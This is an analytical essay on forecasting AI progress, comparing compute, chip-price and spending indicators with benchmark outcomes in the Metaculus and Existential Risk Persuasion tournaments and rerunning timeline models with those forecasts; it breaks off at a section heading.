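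If demand for AI is making hardware expensive, high prices are a sign that AI is booming. Forecasters normally treat high prices as a sign of slower AI progress, which would be the wrong conclusion in this case.

Some of the evidence fits this reversal, including the component shortages that ITPro linked to the TOP500 slowdown. Epoch AI reported in its November overview that demand for AI chips continued to outstrip supply. Nvidia also earns a large margin on each chip, so its prices partly reflect strong demand. In Epoch AI's sales data, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB200 at the end of 2025 bought 1.8 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on the older H100, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much as one spent on the H100. The Google chip's advantage is partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners close to what the chips cost to make, while Nvidia's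 customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

But the price of a given AI chip did not rise during the boom. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The average dollar also bought much more computing in 2025, when spending was highest, than in any earlier year. For AI chips, then, the usual pattern of more AI going with cheaper computing held at least until the end of 2025.

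Memory and personal computers are more likely places for a reversal. AI companies compete with PC makers for the factories that produce memory. This competition can raise PC prices without making PCs faster, whereas a more expensive new Nvidia chip is usually far better than the one before it. AI growth could therefore worsen a price index for PCs while an index for AI chips improves. ITPro's report covers scarcity among supercomputer builders, so it is limited evidence of how much this competition has affected consumer prices.

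High memory prices may mean that AI companies are buying a lot of memory, but they also raise those companies' costs. Both effects can operate at once, and a forecaster can't tell from the price alone which is larger. Flipping the sign of the indicator would therefore work only if the reversal were stable. A forecaster who knows how much memory AI companies bought already has an AI-specific indicator and isn't relying on a general measure of computing progress.

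### If spending growth slows

Chips have a low weight in the decomposition only while budgets keep more than tripling every year. Korinek observes that current trends could lead to trillion-dollar training runs by the end of the decade, and few companies could increase spending much beyond that. OpenAI noted in 2018 that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run.

Spending showed few signs of slowing by late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Growth in physical capacity may be slowing a little. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast of data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would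 grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

A simple model of a slowdown uses the same arithmetic as before. It assumes that chip price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year and, in the last column, that algorithmic efficiency also keeps tripling each year.

| Yearly growth in spending on the largest runs | Yearly growth in training compute | Chips' share of that growth | Chips' share once algorithms are included |
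|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 5-fold | 25% | 15% |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 37% | 18% |
| None | 1.5-fold | 100% | 27% |

If budgets stayed flat, developers would need four years to increase training compute as much as they now do in one. The whole increase would come from getting more compute per dollar, so chip prices would be a good guide to training compute, as they were before 2010.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the gain from algorithms depends on scale. If so, smaller increases in compute would bring smaller gains. If algorithmic gains fell to the 20-fold per decade estimated for small runs, about 35% a year, chips would supply 57% of the growth in effective compute, more than in any case in the table.

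Before spending slows, however, the forecaster's main uncertainty is whether it will slow. If spending on the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year for four years, it ends up 150 times higher than if it stays flat. Over the same four years, whether chips keep improving by 49% a year or stop improving makes only a fivefold difference. A forecaster who could learn one of the two in advance should therefore choose spending, and turn to chips if spending proved flat.

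The slow improvement of memory is a stronger argument for supply measures. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, per dollar, the capacity of the memory attached to Nvidia's chips grew by 9.0% a year and its bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write data, by 7.8%. Arithmetic per dollar grew about five times as fast. They warn that memory bandwidth could prevent chips from reaching their full speed. If it became the main constraint on AI, useful performance per dollar would grow by closer to 8% a year than 49%, and the usual price-performance charts would be far too optimistic. The recent jump in the capacity to run agents suggests that this hasn't happened yet, but that is only one year of fast growth, and memory has lagged for eighteen years.

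Electricity is a similar case, but forecasters get more notice from it than from charts of chip prices. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so plans become visible long before the chips start running. The largest known AI site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

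These measures cover only the resources supplied to AI, though, and broader totals would leave out much of what matters, such as which sites get the chips. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, but world figures for chip output or electricity would be the same whichever of the two sites got the next million chips.

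## The Metaculus AI progress tournament, 2020 to 2023

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra worked, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of many volunteers. Some questions were about AI and others were about computing or the IT sector in general, so the results show how well roughly the same people predicted both. The forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated most of the general IT indicators.

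According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the tournament opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. It had three rounds of about 30 questions each, on the short, medium and long term, as well as an essay contest. Metaculus also included questions that would resolve only after it had paid out the prizes. One of these, *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)*, is about June 2030 and had a median forecast of 52 exaflop/s.

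Prieto (2023) analysed the results for Open Philanthropy in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. He counted 111 questions, of which 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. Metaculus lists only 90, perhaps because it now counts a question asked about several dates as one question. For each question, he used the site's combined forecast when the question closed, at least four months and often almost two years before the outcome. He also published a spreadsheet with every forecast and outcome.

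### Bias in opposite directions

To look for bias, Prieto recorded the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. If an outcome fell at the 90th percentile, the forecast had given a 90% probability to lower values. He flipped the scale for questions where a lower number means faster progress, so a high percentile means that progress was faster than forecasters expected. If forecasts are unbiased and appropriately confident, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

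Together, the 69 outcomes passed this test. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a sample departs from an expected distribution, found no statistically significant difference between them and an even spread, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The averages below come from his spreadsheet.

| Prieto's group | Examples | Resolved questions | Average percentile of the outcome |
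|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Records on image and language tests | 32 | 63 |
| Economic indicators | Software's share of US GDP, technology share prices | 10 | 37 |
| Compute | TOP500 totals, GPU price-performance, largest training run | 10 | 24 |
| Publications | New preprints in a branch of machine learning | 17 | 23 |

Prieto's 95% confidence interval for benchmarks did not overlap with those for compute and publications, and it overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only 2 percentage points. In Prieto's regression, all three groups came out below benchmarks, with p-values under 0.01. The result for economic indicators is weaker, since their outcomes were also consistent with no bias.

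Both comparisons treat the 69 outcomes as independent, but they were not. For example, three questions were about the combined speed of the TOP500 on different dates, so a year of slow growth in supercomputer speed could make the forecasts for more than one of them less accurate.

Prieto suggested that AI might be advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lagged behind. But he saw problems with this reading. TOP500 machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs. The number of preprints in a six-month period may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. He also warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results.

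*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* had earlier found weak evidence of the opposite, that forecasters expected more AI progress than occurred, but it combined all kinds of AI questions. When Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked how seriously to take the new finding, Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that the site's forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He thought they had probably already started to correct for it.

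### How accurate the forecasts were

Prieto measured accuracy with a log score, which compares the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome with a baseline that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely. Each extra point means the forecast gave the outcome twice as much probability relative to the baseline, so a score of 1 means twice the baseline probability and a score of −1 means half.

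The tournament forecasts had a mean score of 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. On average, they gave the actual outcome about 1.6 times the probability that an even spread would have given it, compared with about 4.5 times for all the numerical questions. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero.

Mühlbacher objected to both comparisons. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because it correctly gives rolls such as 2 and 12 a lower probability and so scores worse when they come up. Many tournament questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for Metaculus. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. He had found no relation between score and time to resolution within the tournament, but none of its questions closed only days or weeks before the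 outcome, so he couldn't tell how much easier those would have been.

The mean also hides large differences. The 17 questions on general IT (listed in the next part) averaged 0.11, but the two on GPU prices scored very poorly, at −8.1 and −5.7. The other 15 averaged 1.04.

The benchmark questions averaged 0.79, and nearly all of that came from four questions where the outcome was at or near the existing record and the forecast was concentrated close to it. The other 28 averaged 0.04, which is hardly better than a forecast spread evenly over the range Metaculus allowed. These averages depend partly on how wide that range was for each question. Still, apart from GPU prices, participants seem to have predicted computing and the IT sector better than they predicted benchmarks, and a forecaster learns less from an indicator that people can already predict well.

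### General IT against benchmarks

Prieto's groups don't separate general IT from AI. His compute group includes the largest AI training run, while the IT sector's share of the economy is in another group. Regrouping the data in his spreadsheet by kind of indicator gives an average percentile of 31 for general IT and 63 for benchmarks. Prieto did not publish these averages, which are new calculations from his data.

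The recount includes these 17 general IT questions:

- three on the combined speed of the TOP500, one on its fastest machine and two on America's share of its total speed
- two on GPU price-performance
- three on software and information services as a share of US GDP
- two on the weight of IT and communications companies in the S&P 500
- two on the price of IGM, a fund that holds technology shares, and one on the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company
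- one on US output of semiconductors and related products.

The benchmark group is the same as Prieto's. The recount leaves out the 17 publication questions, two questions on the largest training run, and one question on how far American jobs had been automated.

Four pairs show how much the results varied. COCO tests whether a model can draw boxes around objects in photographs. PASCAL-Context tests whether it can label every pixel, and SQuAD 2.0 tests whether it can answer questions about short passages.

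| Outcome date | Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | TOP500 combined speed, exaflop/s | 3.17 | 2.80 | 20 |
| June 2021 | COCO record | 57.4 | 58.7 | 97 |
| January 2022 | GPU price-performance | 68.8 | 23.2 | 0 |
| January 2022 | COCO record | 58.9 | 63.3 | 93 |
| Third quarter of 2022 | Software's share of US GDP | 3.29% | 3.13% | 19 |
| February 2023 | SQuAD 2.0 record | 91.9 | 90.9 | 11 |
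| February 2023 | Price of IGM | $461 | $281 | 4 |
| February 2023 | PASCAL-Context record | 63.6 | 68.9 | 92 |

A percentile measures how surprising an outcome was under the forecast, not how large the error was. The COCO record for June 2021 beat the median by only 1.3 points, but half the forecast's probability lay in a range just 0.3 points wide. No benchmark record beat its median forecast by more than 8%, whereas the median forecast for GPU price-performance in January 2022 was almost three times the outcome. On benchmarks, forecasters were often only slightly wrong but far too confident.

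Prieto's notes suggest why. On several image benchmarks, months passed without a new record, and forecasters came to expect no change. Then a better result appeared after the question closed, often in line with the trend of previous years. Forecasters erred more by not allowing for irregular publication than by not foreseeing a breakthrough.

If so, the bias should shrink over longer periods, when single papers matter less. It does:

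| Period of the outcome | General IT: average percentile (questions) | Benchmarks: average percentile (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 40 (7) | 77 (11) |
| Second half of 2021 and January 2022 | 26 (4) | 65 (10) |
| Second half of 2022 and February 2023 | 24 (6) | 47 (11) |

By the last period, benchmark results were close to what forecasters had expected almost two years earlier. The claim that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress is therefore based on their shorter-term forecasts.

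In the last period, the chosen benchmarks became a poor guide to AI progress. The outcomes for SQuAD 2.0, two language-modelling tests, the street-scene test Cityscapes and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge were the same in February 2023 as in January 2022, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates. For some of these tests, the 2023 question excluded models trained on extra data, which made a new record harder to set. Researchers had probably also moved on to other tests. Forecasters who wrongly expected higher SQuAD scores may still have been right that language models would improve.

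### The price of graphics cards

The question about GPUs measured performance per dollar, using scores on the graphics benchmark G3D Mark. Forecasters' medians were 62.9 for June 2021 and 68.8 for January 2022, which imply growth of about 17% a year. That is slower than the past growth in computation per dollar, which Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* put at 32% a year, or a doubling about every 2.5 years. The outcomes were still below the forecasts, at 40.8 and 23.2.

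The Metaculus community did not expect this. The question *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* had a range of 40 to 120, and for January 2022 the community gave only a 2% chance to a value below 40.

Graphics cards had become much more expensive but no slower. PC Gamer's *Average graphics card prices have halved since the start of 2022* (2022) reports that the average price manufacturers received rose from about $267 in mid-2019 to $1,077 in mid-2021. It attributes the rise to pandemic demand, disrupted supply chains and people using the cards to mine the cryptocurrency ethereum. Digital Trends reports that miners bought a quarter of all GPUs sold in the first half of 2021.

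However, the timing fits only partly. According to HotHardware's *Radeon Graphics Card Prices Plunge Below MSRP Amid Crypto Crash* (2022), prices for Nvidia's newest cards in German shops peaked in May 2021 at 218% above list price. TechSpot's *As we ease into 2022, GPU prices are no longer trending upward* (2022) puts the markup at 89% by early January, and Tom's Guide's *GPU prices finally dropping and you can thank the crypto crash* (2022) puts it at 77% later that month. Yet performance per dollar on the Metaculus measure fell by 43% between June 2021 and January 2022.

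An 89% markup would reduce performance per dollar by a factor of 1.9, but the January outcome was below the median forecast by a factor of 3. High prices can explain why both outcomes were bad, but not why the second was worse. The difference may be due to which cards were for sale. AI Impacts notes that lists of this kind can include older hardware that has become cheap, and the measure would have dropped if those bargains had disappeared.

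The shock was temporary. Card prices had roughly halved by mid-2022, and Metaculus shows an outcome of 80.1 for a third date. Prieto therefore treated the two GPU misses as weak evidence of a lasting bias.

### Share prices, supercomputers and repeated questions

The 2022 stock market fall affected two more of the general IT questions. In February 2023, IGM was 39% below the median forecast and Alphabet 43% below. Prieto thought the Alphabet forecast, which implied growth of about 12% a year, had been bullish even without the slump. Share prices also respond to interest rates and investors' mood, so these two misses are poor evidence that technology was advancing more slowly than expected.

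Prieto recalled that China had not reported all its supercomputers to the TOP500, which would raise America's share of the list and lower the list's combined speed. The results for November 2022 fit this. America's share was 43.7%, above the median forecast of 38.6%, and the combined speed was 4.86 exaflop/s, below the median forecast of 5.42. The two questions about America's share also measure where computers are rather than how much computing there is, so it makes sense to try the recount without them.

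| Questions included | General IT: average percentile | Benchmarks: average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 63 |
| Without America's share of the TOP500 | 27 | 63 |
| Without GPU prices, Alphabet and IGM in 2023 | 40 | 63 |
| Without three benchmark questions decided at the edge of the permitted range | 31 | 69 |
| Repeated questions averaged first, so that each series counts once | 29 | 62 |

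In every row, general IT results fall below the middle of the forecast and benchmark results fall above it. But removing four questions affected by card prices and the stock market cuts the general IT shortfall from 19 points to 10, so about half of it came from two shocks that had little to do with AI.

Counting each series once leaves nine general IT series and 13 benchmark series. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 13 to 45 for the general IT series and 45 to 79 for the benchmark series. The gap between the two kinds of indicator is still statistically significant, but the benchmark average no longer differs reliably from what unbiased forecasts would produce. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the same shocks affected different series and many of the same people forecast them.

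Separately, Prieto doubted that supercomputers were relevant to AI. If TOP500 machines contribute little to AI, a disappointing total is no evidence about AI, however well or badly people predicted it. The same objection applies to the graphics-card question.

### Whether one surprise helps to predict the other

Forecasters' opposite errors on benchmarks and computing do not show that general indicators fail to predict AI progress. Forecasters could guess, on average, 5 points too low on a benchmark and 10% too high on chip performance even if every unexpected rise in chip performance were followed by an unexpected rise in the benchmark. As with departures from trend, the better test is whether benchmarks exceed their forecasts by more when computing does better than expected.

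The tournament has only three main outcome dates, which is far too few for that. The two kinds of surprise did move in the same direction across those dates, with the general IT average falling from the 40th to the 24th percentile and the benchmark average from the 77th to the 47th. But the later outcomes also came from longer forecasts, which could explain both declines.

Metaculus could have asked the question more directly, for instance by requesting two COCO forecasts, one assuming GPU price-performance stayed above 40 and one assuming it fell below. The difference between the two would have shown how much forecasters thought the GPU figure mattered, and the outcome would have shown whether adjusting for it helped. None of the 69 resolved questions had this form.

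January 2022 is the closest thing to an experiment, because computing was so far off its trend for reasons unrelated to AI. A forecaster who knew a year in advance that GPU price-performance would be a third of what people expected might well have lowered the COCO forecast of 58.9. That would have made the forecast less accurate, because the record reached 63.3.

This is one pair, chosen for its large contrast, and the effect of expensive cards may take more than a year to appear. In addition, well-funded laboratories train models on data-centre chips, often ones they already own. The episode suggests that a price index for gaming cards can be misleading about AI, but it is much weaker evidence about the price of the chips AI developers use.

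### The largest training run

Two resolved questions were about an AI-specific input, the largest amount of compute ever used in a training run, measured in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Prieto counted the forecasts on both questions as overestimates.

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* gives an outcome of about 13,500 for January 2022, compared with a community median of 17,000. Prieto's spreadsheet places the outcome at the 12th percentile of the site's combined forecast. That must be an error, because the quartiles in the same row put it between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which makes it an unsurprising result.

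The outcome for February 2023 was about 31,700 petaFLOPS-days, against a median forecast of 57,300. This figure almost certainly doesn't include GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and said had finished training in August 2022. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute the training used, but Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or some 240,000 petaFLOPS-days. That is nearly eight times the official outcome and twice the forecast's 75th percentile of 117,000.

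If the question was about the largest run that had happened, as its wording suggests, forecasters underestimated its size rather than overestimating it. The outcome would then resemble the short-range benchmark results more than the TOP500 ones. If it was about the largest run made public, Metaculus resolved it correctly, but the answer reflects what developers disclosed more than what they had built. Training compute is more closely related to AI capability than any of the 17 general IT indicators, but outsiders may learn of a record only months after the run ends, and then only as an estimate.

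## Compute forecasts and risk forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Metaculus tournament covered progress in AI and computing, but not the harm AI might do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, participants forecast the price of computing, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the probability that AI would cause human extinction.

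The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accuracy on short-range questions, and 89 experts on AI, biological risk, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how the participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their own forecasts over four stages. The Institute gave prizes for good arguments. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so on long-range questions the Institute also rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

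The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, gave the AI figures as 6% and 1%, but those are the medians for all causes.

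Such small probabilities may depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee thought the effect would be smaller for tournament participants, but the Institute hadn't tested this.

### What participants expected from compute

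The table compares the two groups' forecasts. The growth figures are ranges inferred in the Hadshar analysis from each group's median 5th- and 95th-percentile forecasts.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 (median) | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost, 2024 to 2050 | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
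| Yearly growth in the efficiency of image-classifier training, 2024 to 2030 | 23% to 58% | 41% to 70% |

The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was probably already too low when they submitted it. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. The experts did little better, since their forecast for 2024 was about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training run of 2023.

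The longer-range forecasts look worse. The superforecasters' medians imply that the cost of the largest experiment will double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. If costs rose from GPT-4's $50 million at the 3.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates, they passed $300 million around the beginning of 2024. That date is an extrapolation, but $300 million is also about 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

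The teams' written arguments help to explain the error. People with low forecasts mostly multiplied the cost of recent projects by a modest factor. They argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. One team didn't expect GPT-4 to be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year. People with high forecasts started from what technology companies or governments could afford.

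Superforecasters also underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy. Their median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, with a range of 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already outside that range. Some participants started from old price data and so unknowingly predicted a future price above the current one. In the longer run, superforecasters expected computing per dollar to double every 4.1 years, which is growth of 18% a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of 49% a year for AI chips since 2023.

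Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament had made the opposite mistake about graphics cards. The two questions measured performance differently, so the results don't contradict each other. But the Metaculus results don't show that forecasters generally expect too much from computing.

### Whether higher compute forecasts went with higher risk

The natural test is whether individual forecasters who expected more compute also gave a higher probability of extinction from AI. The Institute's posts on the tournament don't report this correlation, so we can only compare groups.

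Experts forecast somewhat more spending than superforecasters did, and a much higher AI risk. This is very weak evidence that one forecast led to the other, because there are only two groups and they differed in many other ways. For example, 42% of experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

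The compute forecasts and the extinction forecast also come from different samples of experts. Only 14 to 21 experts answered the compute questions, and too few of them were AI specialists to analyze separately, whereas the 3% extinction risk is the median forecast of AI experts alone.

Two other results suggest that compute forecasts explain little of the disagreement about risk. First, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and expecting cheap chips is unlikely to make someone more worried about nuclear war. Second, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the people most and least worried about AI and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators, though the most worried could still have expected faster progress later in the century.

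### The forecasts in Cotra's model

Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, shows what the superforecasters' compute forecasts would mean for timelines. Hadshar reran it as follows:

1. The 2024 medians supplied the starting values for computing per dollar and for spending on the largest run.
2. The change between the 2024 and 2050 medians supplied the growth rates of both.
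3. Forecasts of training efficiency on ImageNet for 2024 and 2030 supplied the rate of algorithmic progress, which the rerun extended to 2100.
4. Everything else stayed as Cotra had set it, including her probabilities for how much training compute transformative AI needs.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest run at the start | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
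| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute that a method needs halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the training compute is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% |

Cotra had argued that spending would double every two years until 2040, but when she reviewed the post, she confirmed that doubling every 2.5 years was a fair rate from 2025 onwards.

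With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar's post on timelines gives 2080 for the same exercise, but the model's output probabilities of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 fit 2090 better. The most aggressive ends of the superforecasters' ranges give a median of about 2065, and the most conservative ends give one after 2100.

Spending accounts for more of the gap between Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters' than the price of computing does. Over 25 years, computing per dollar rises about 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate and about 70-fold at the superforecasters' rate, a 15-fold difference. Spending also rises about 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate, until it reaches her cap of 1% of GDP, but only eightfold at the superforecasters' rate, a difference of about 130-fold. The superforecasters also start from a much smaller budget. Hadshar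 likewise found that growth in spending was the biggest single reason for the difference in dates.

Superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about only one input, algorithms. The comparison is loose because they forecast progress on one image test, while she forecast progress on a transformative task. But the results hardly changed when Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' rate to a halving every 2.7 years to allow for this difference.

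The experts' compute forecasts tended to be about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but the two groups' medians gave similar results in Cotra's model. If that model is roughly right, the groups' disagreement about compute was too small to matter much for timelines.

### The forecasts in the Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, an interactive model from May 2023, also forecasts when developers will be able to train transformative AI. It estimates the necessary compute by extrapolating scaling laws instead of comparing AI with brains and evolution. The model's default inputs extend past trends, and Epoch AI warned that the results did not represent its staff's overall view.

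Hadshar replaced the model's inputs for current spending, growth in spending and algorithmic progress with tournament forecasts. The model's results vary slightly between runs, so the figures are averages of five runs.

| Result | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
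| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The tournament's question about the price of computing did not match the model's hardware input, so Hadshar left hardware at Epoch AI's default. The whole 29-year delay for superforecasters therefore comes from slower growth in spending and slower progress in algorithms. Current spending had very little effect, so the error about GPT-4's cost is unimportant by itself. The growth rate of spending does matter, and Epoch AI's range for it, 34% to 91% a year, did not overlap with either group's.

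### The dates participants gave directly

Participants also answered several questions about AI timelines directly rather than through a model. "Advanced AI" in the table means a single system that passes four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine. The last two rows come from a survey that the Institute ran between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament.

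| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when the Institute asked them directly (last row). With their compute forecasts as inputs, Cotra's model gives 35% and the Direct Approach gives 53%.

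Part of this gap comes from definitions. The survey counted AI as transformative only if world output in one year exceeded that of every earlier year by more than 15%, whereas Cotra's model calculates when the training compute becomes affordable. A superforecaster could accept the 35% and still answer 3.75% if they thought affordable compute had only about a one-in-nine chance of leading to such growth by 2070. But their scepticism would then be almost entirely about something other than compute.

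The forecasters may also have thought that transformative AI needs far more compute than Cotra assumed, but the Institute did not ask them about this. The gap therefore shows that they did not get their timelines by combining their compute forecasts with either model's assumptions, but it doesn't prove that they ignored compute. Hadshar thinks it very likely that they would have rejected those assumptions.

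Experts thought transformative AI by 2070 was 4.3 times as likely as superforecasters did. In the Direct Approach model, it is only 1.2 times as likely with the experts' inputs as with the superforecasters' (65% against 53%). If the model is right, differences in the groups' forecasts of spending and algorithms therefore explain roughly a seventh of their disagreement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

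However, the direct answers are not a reliable standard for comparison. Superforecasters gave a 3% chance of the same 15% growth by 2100, but the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. They also gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligence, would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under the survey's definition. The 20.5% figure happens to match the 20% from Cotra's model for 2050, so someone who compared only those two numbers might conclude that superforecasters had derived their timelines from compute after all.

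### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

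| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI experts, who were more worried about extinction, were less surprised by all four results. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, because the questions also covered subjects such as climate technology, where forecasters expected too much progress. Experts in that field predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50.

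The Institute then checked whether participants with more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of risk for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A forecaster's score on the short-run questions therefore helps little in deciding whether to believe their estimate of extinction risk.

This doesn't show that being right about AI progress is unrelated to views on AI risk. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have gained points on AI and lost them on hydrogen, and the overall score would not show either effect. A more relevant check would use only the AI questions, but it would rank people on only four closely related results.

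The Institute also found that individual participants did not beat a simple formula that continued each past trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. The Institute's summary gives no outcomes for the compute questions, but participants would also have forecast spending more accurately by continuing the past trend. A forum post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, almost entirely disregards the tournament's spending forecasts because those for 2024 and 2030 look so wrong.

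In 2030, the Institute will also score forecasts of advanced AI and of software and information services' share of US GDP. The same people forecast extinction risk, so the Institute could then test whether those who were right about AI, or about GDP share as a general IT indicator, had given higher or lower risks.

The tournament can't show whether faster AI progress has changed anyone's view of the risk, because participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly. If the institute also asks them about extinction, their answers could show whether people raise their estimates of the risk when AI progresses faster than they expected. An earlier follow-up study gives some reason to expect only small changes. According to Karger's interview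 with Rodriguez and Harris, sceptics and worried participants were about 25 percentage points apart on AI risk, and they expected the answer to the most useful short-term question to close only about one point of that gap.

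## Which indicators would move forecasts of AI extinction risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was, but not what evidence would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) studied that question for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters which future events would most change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The study defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

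In interviews of about an hour, each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, thought of events with at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and picked the one that would raise the probability of extinction most. The interviewee then assumed that this event had happened and repeated the process for two later dates. This produces a "conditional tree", a diagram of how the risk changes as one event follows another. The Institute offered $1,000 for the most informative questions, and its staff developed the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

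Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then rated a selection of the questions, estimating how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. Each expert saw only three or six questions, so no question has more than six expert ratings.

### How the scores work

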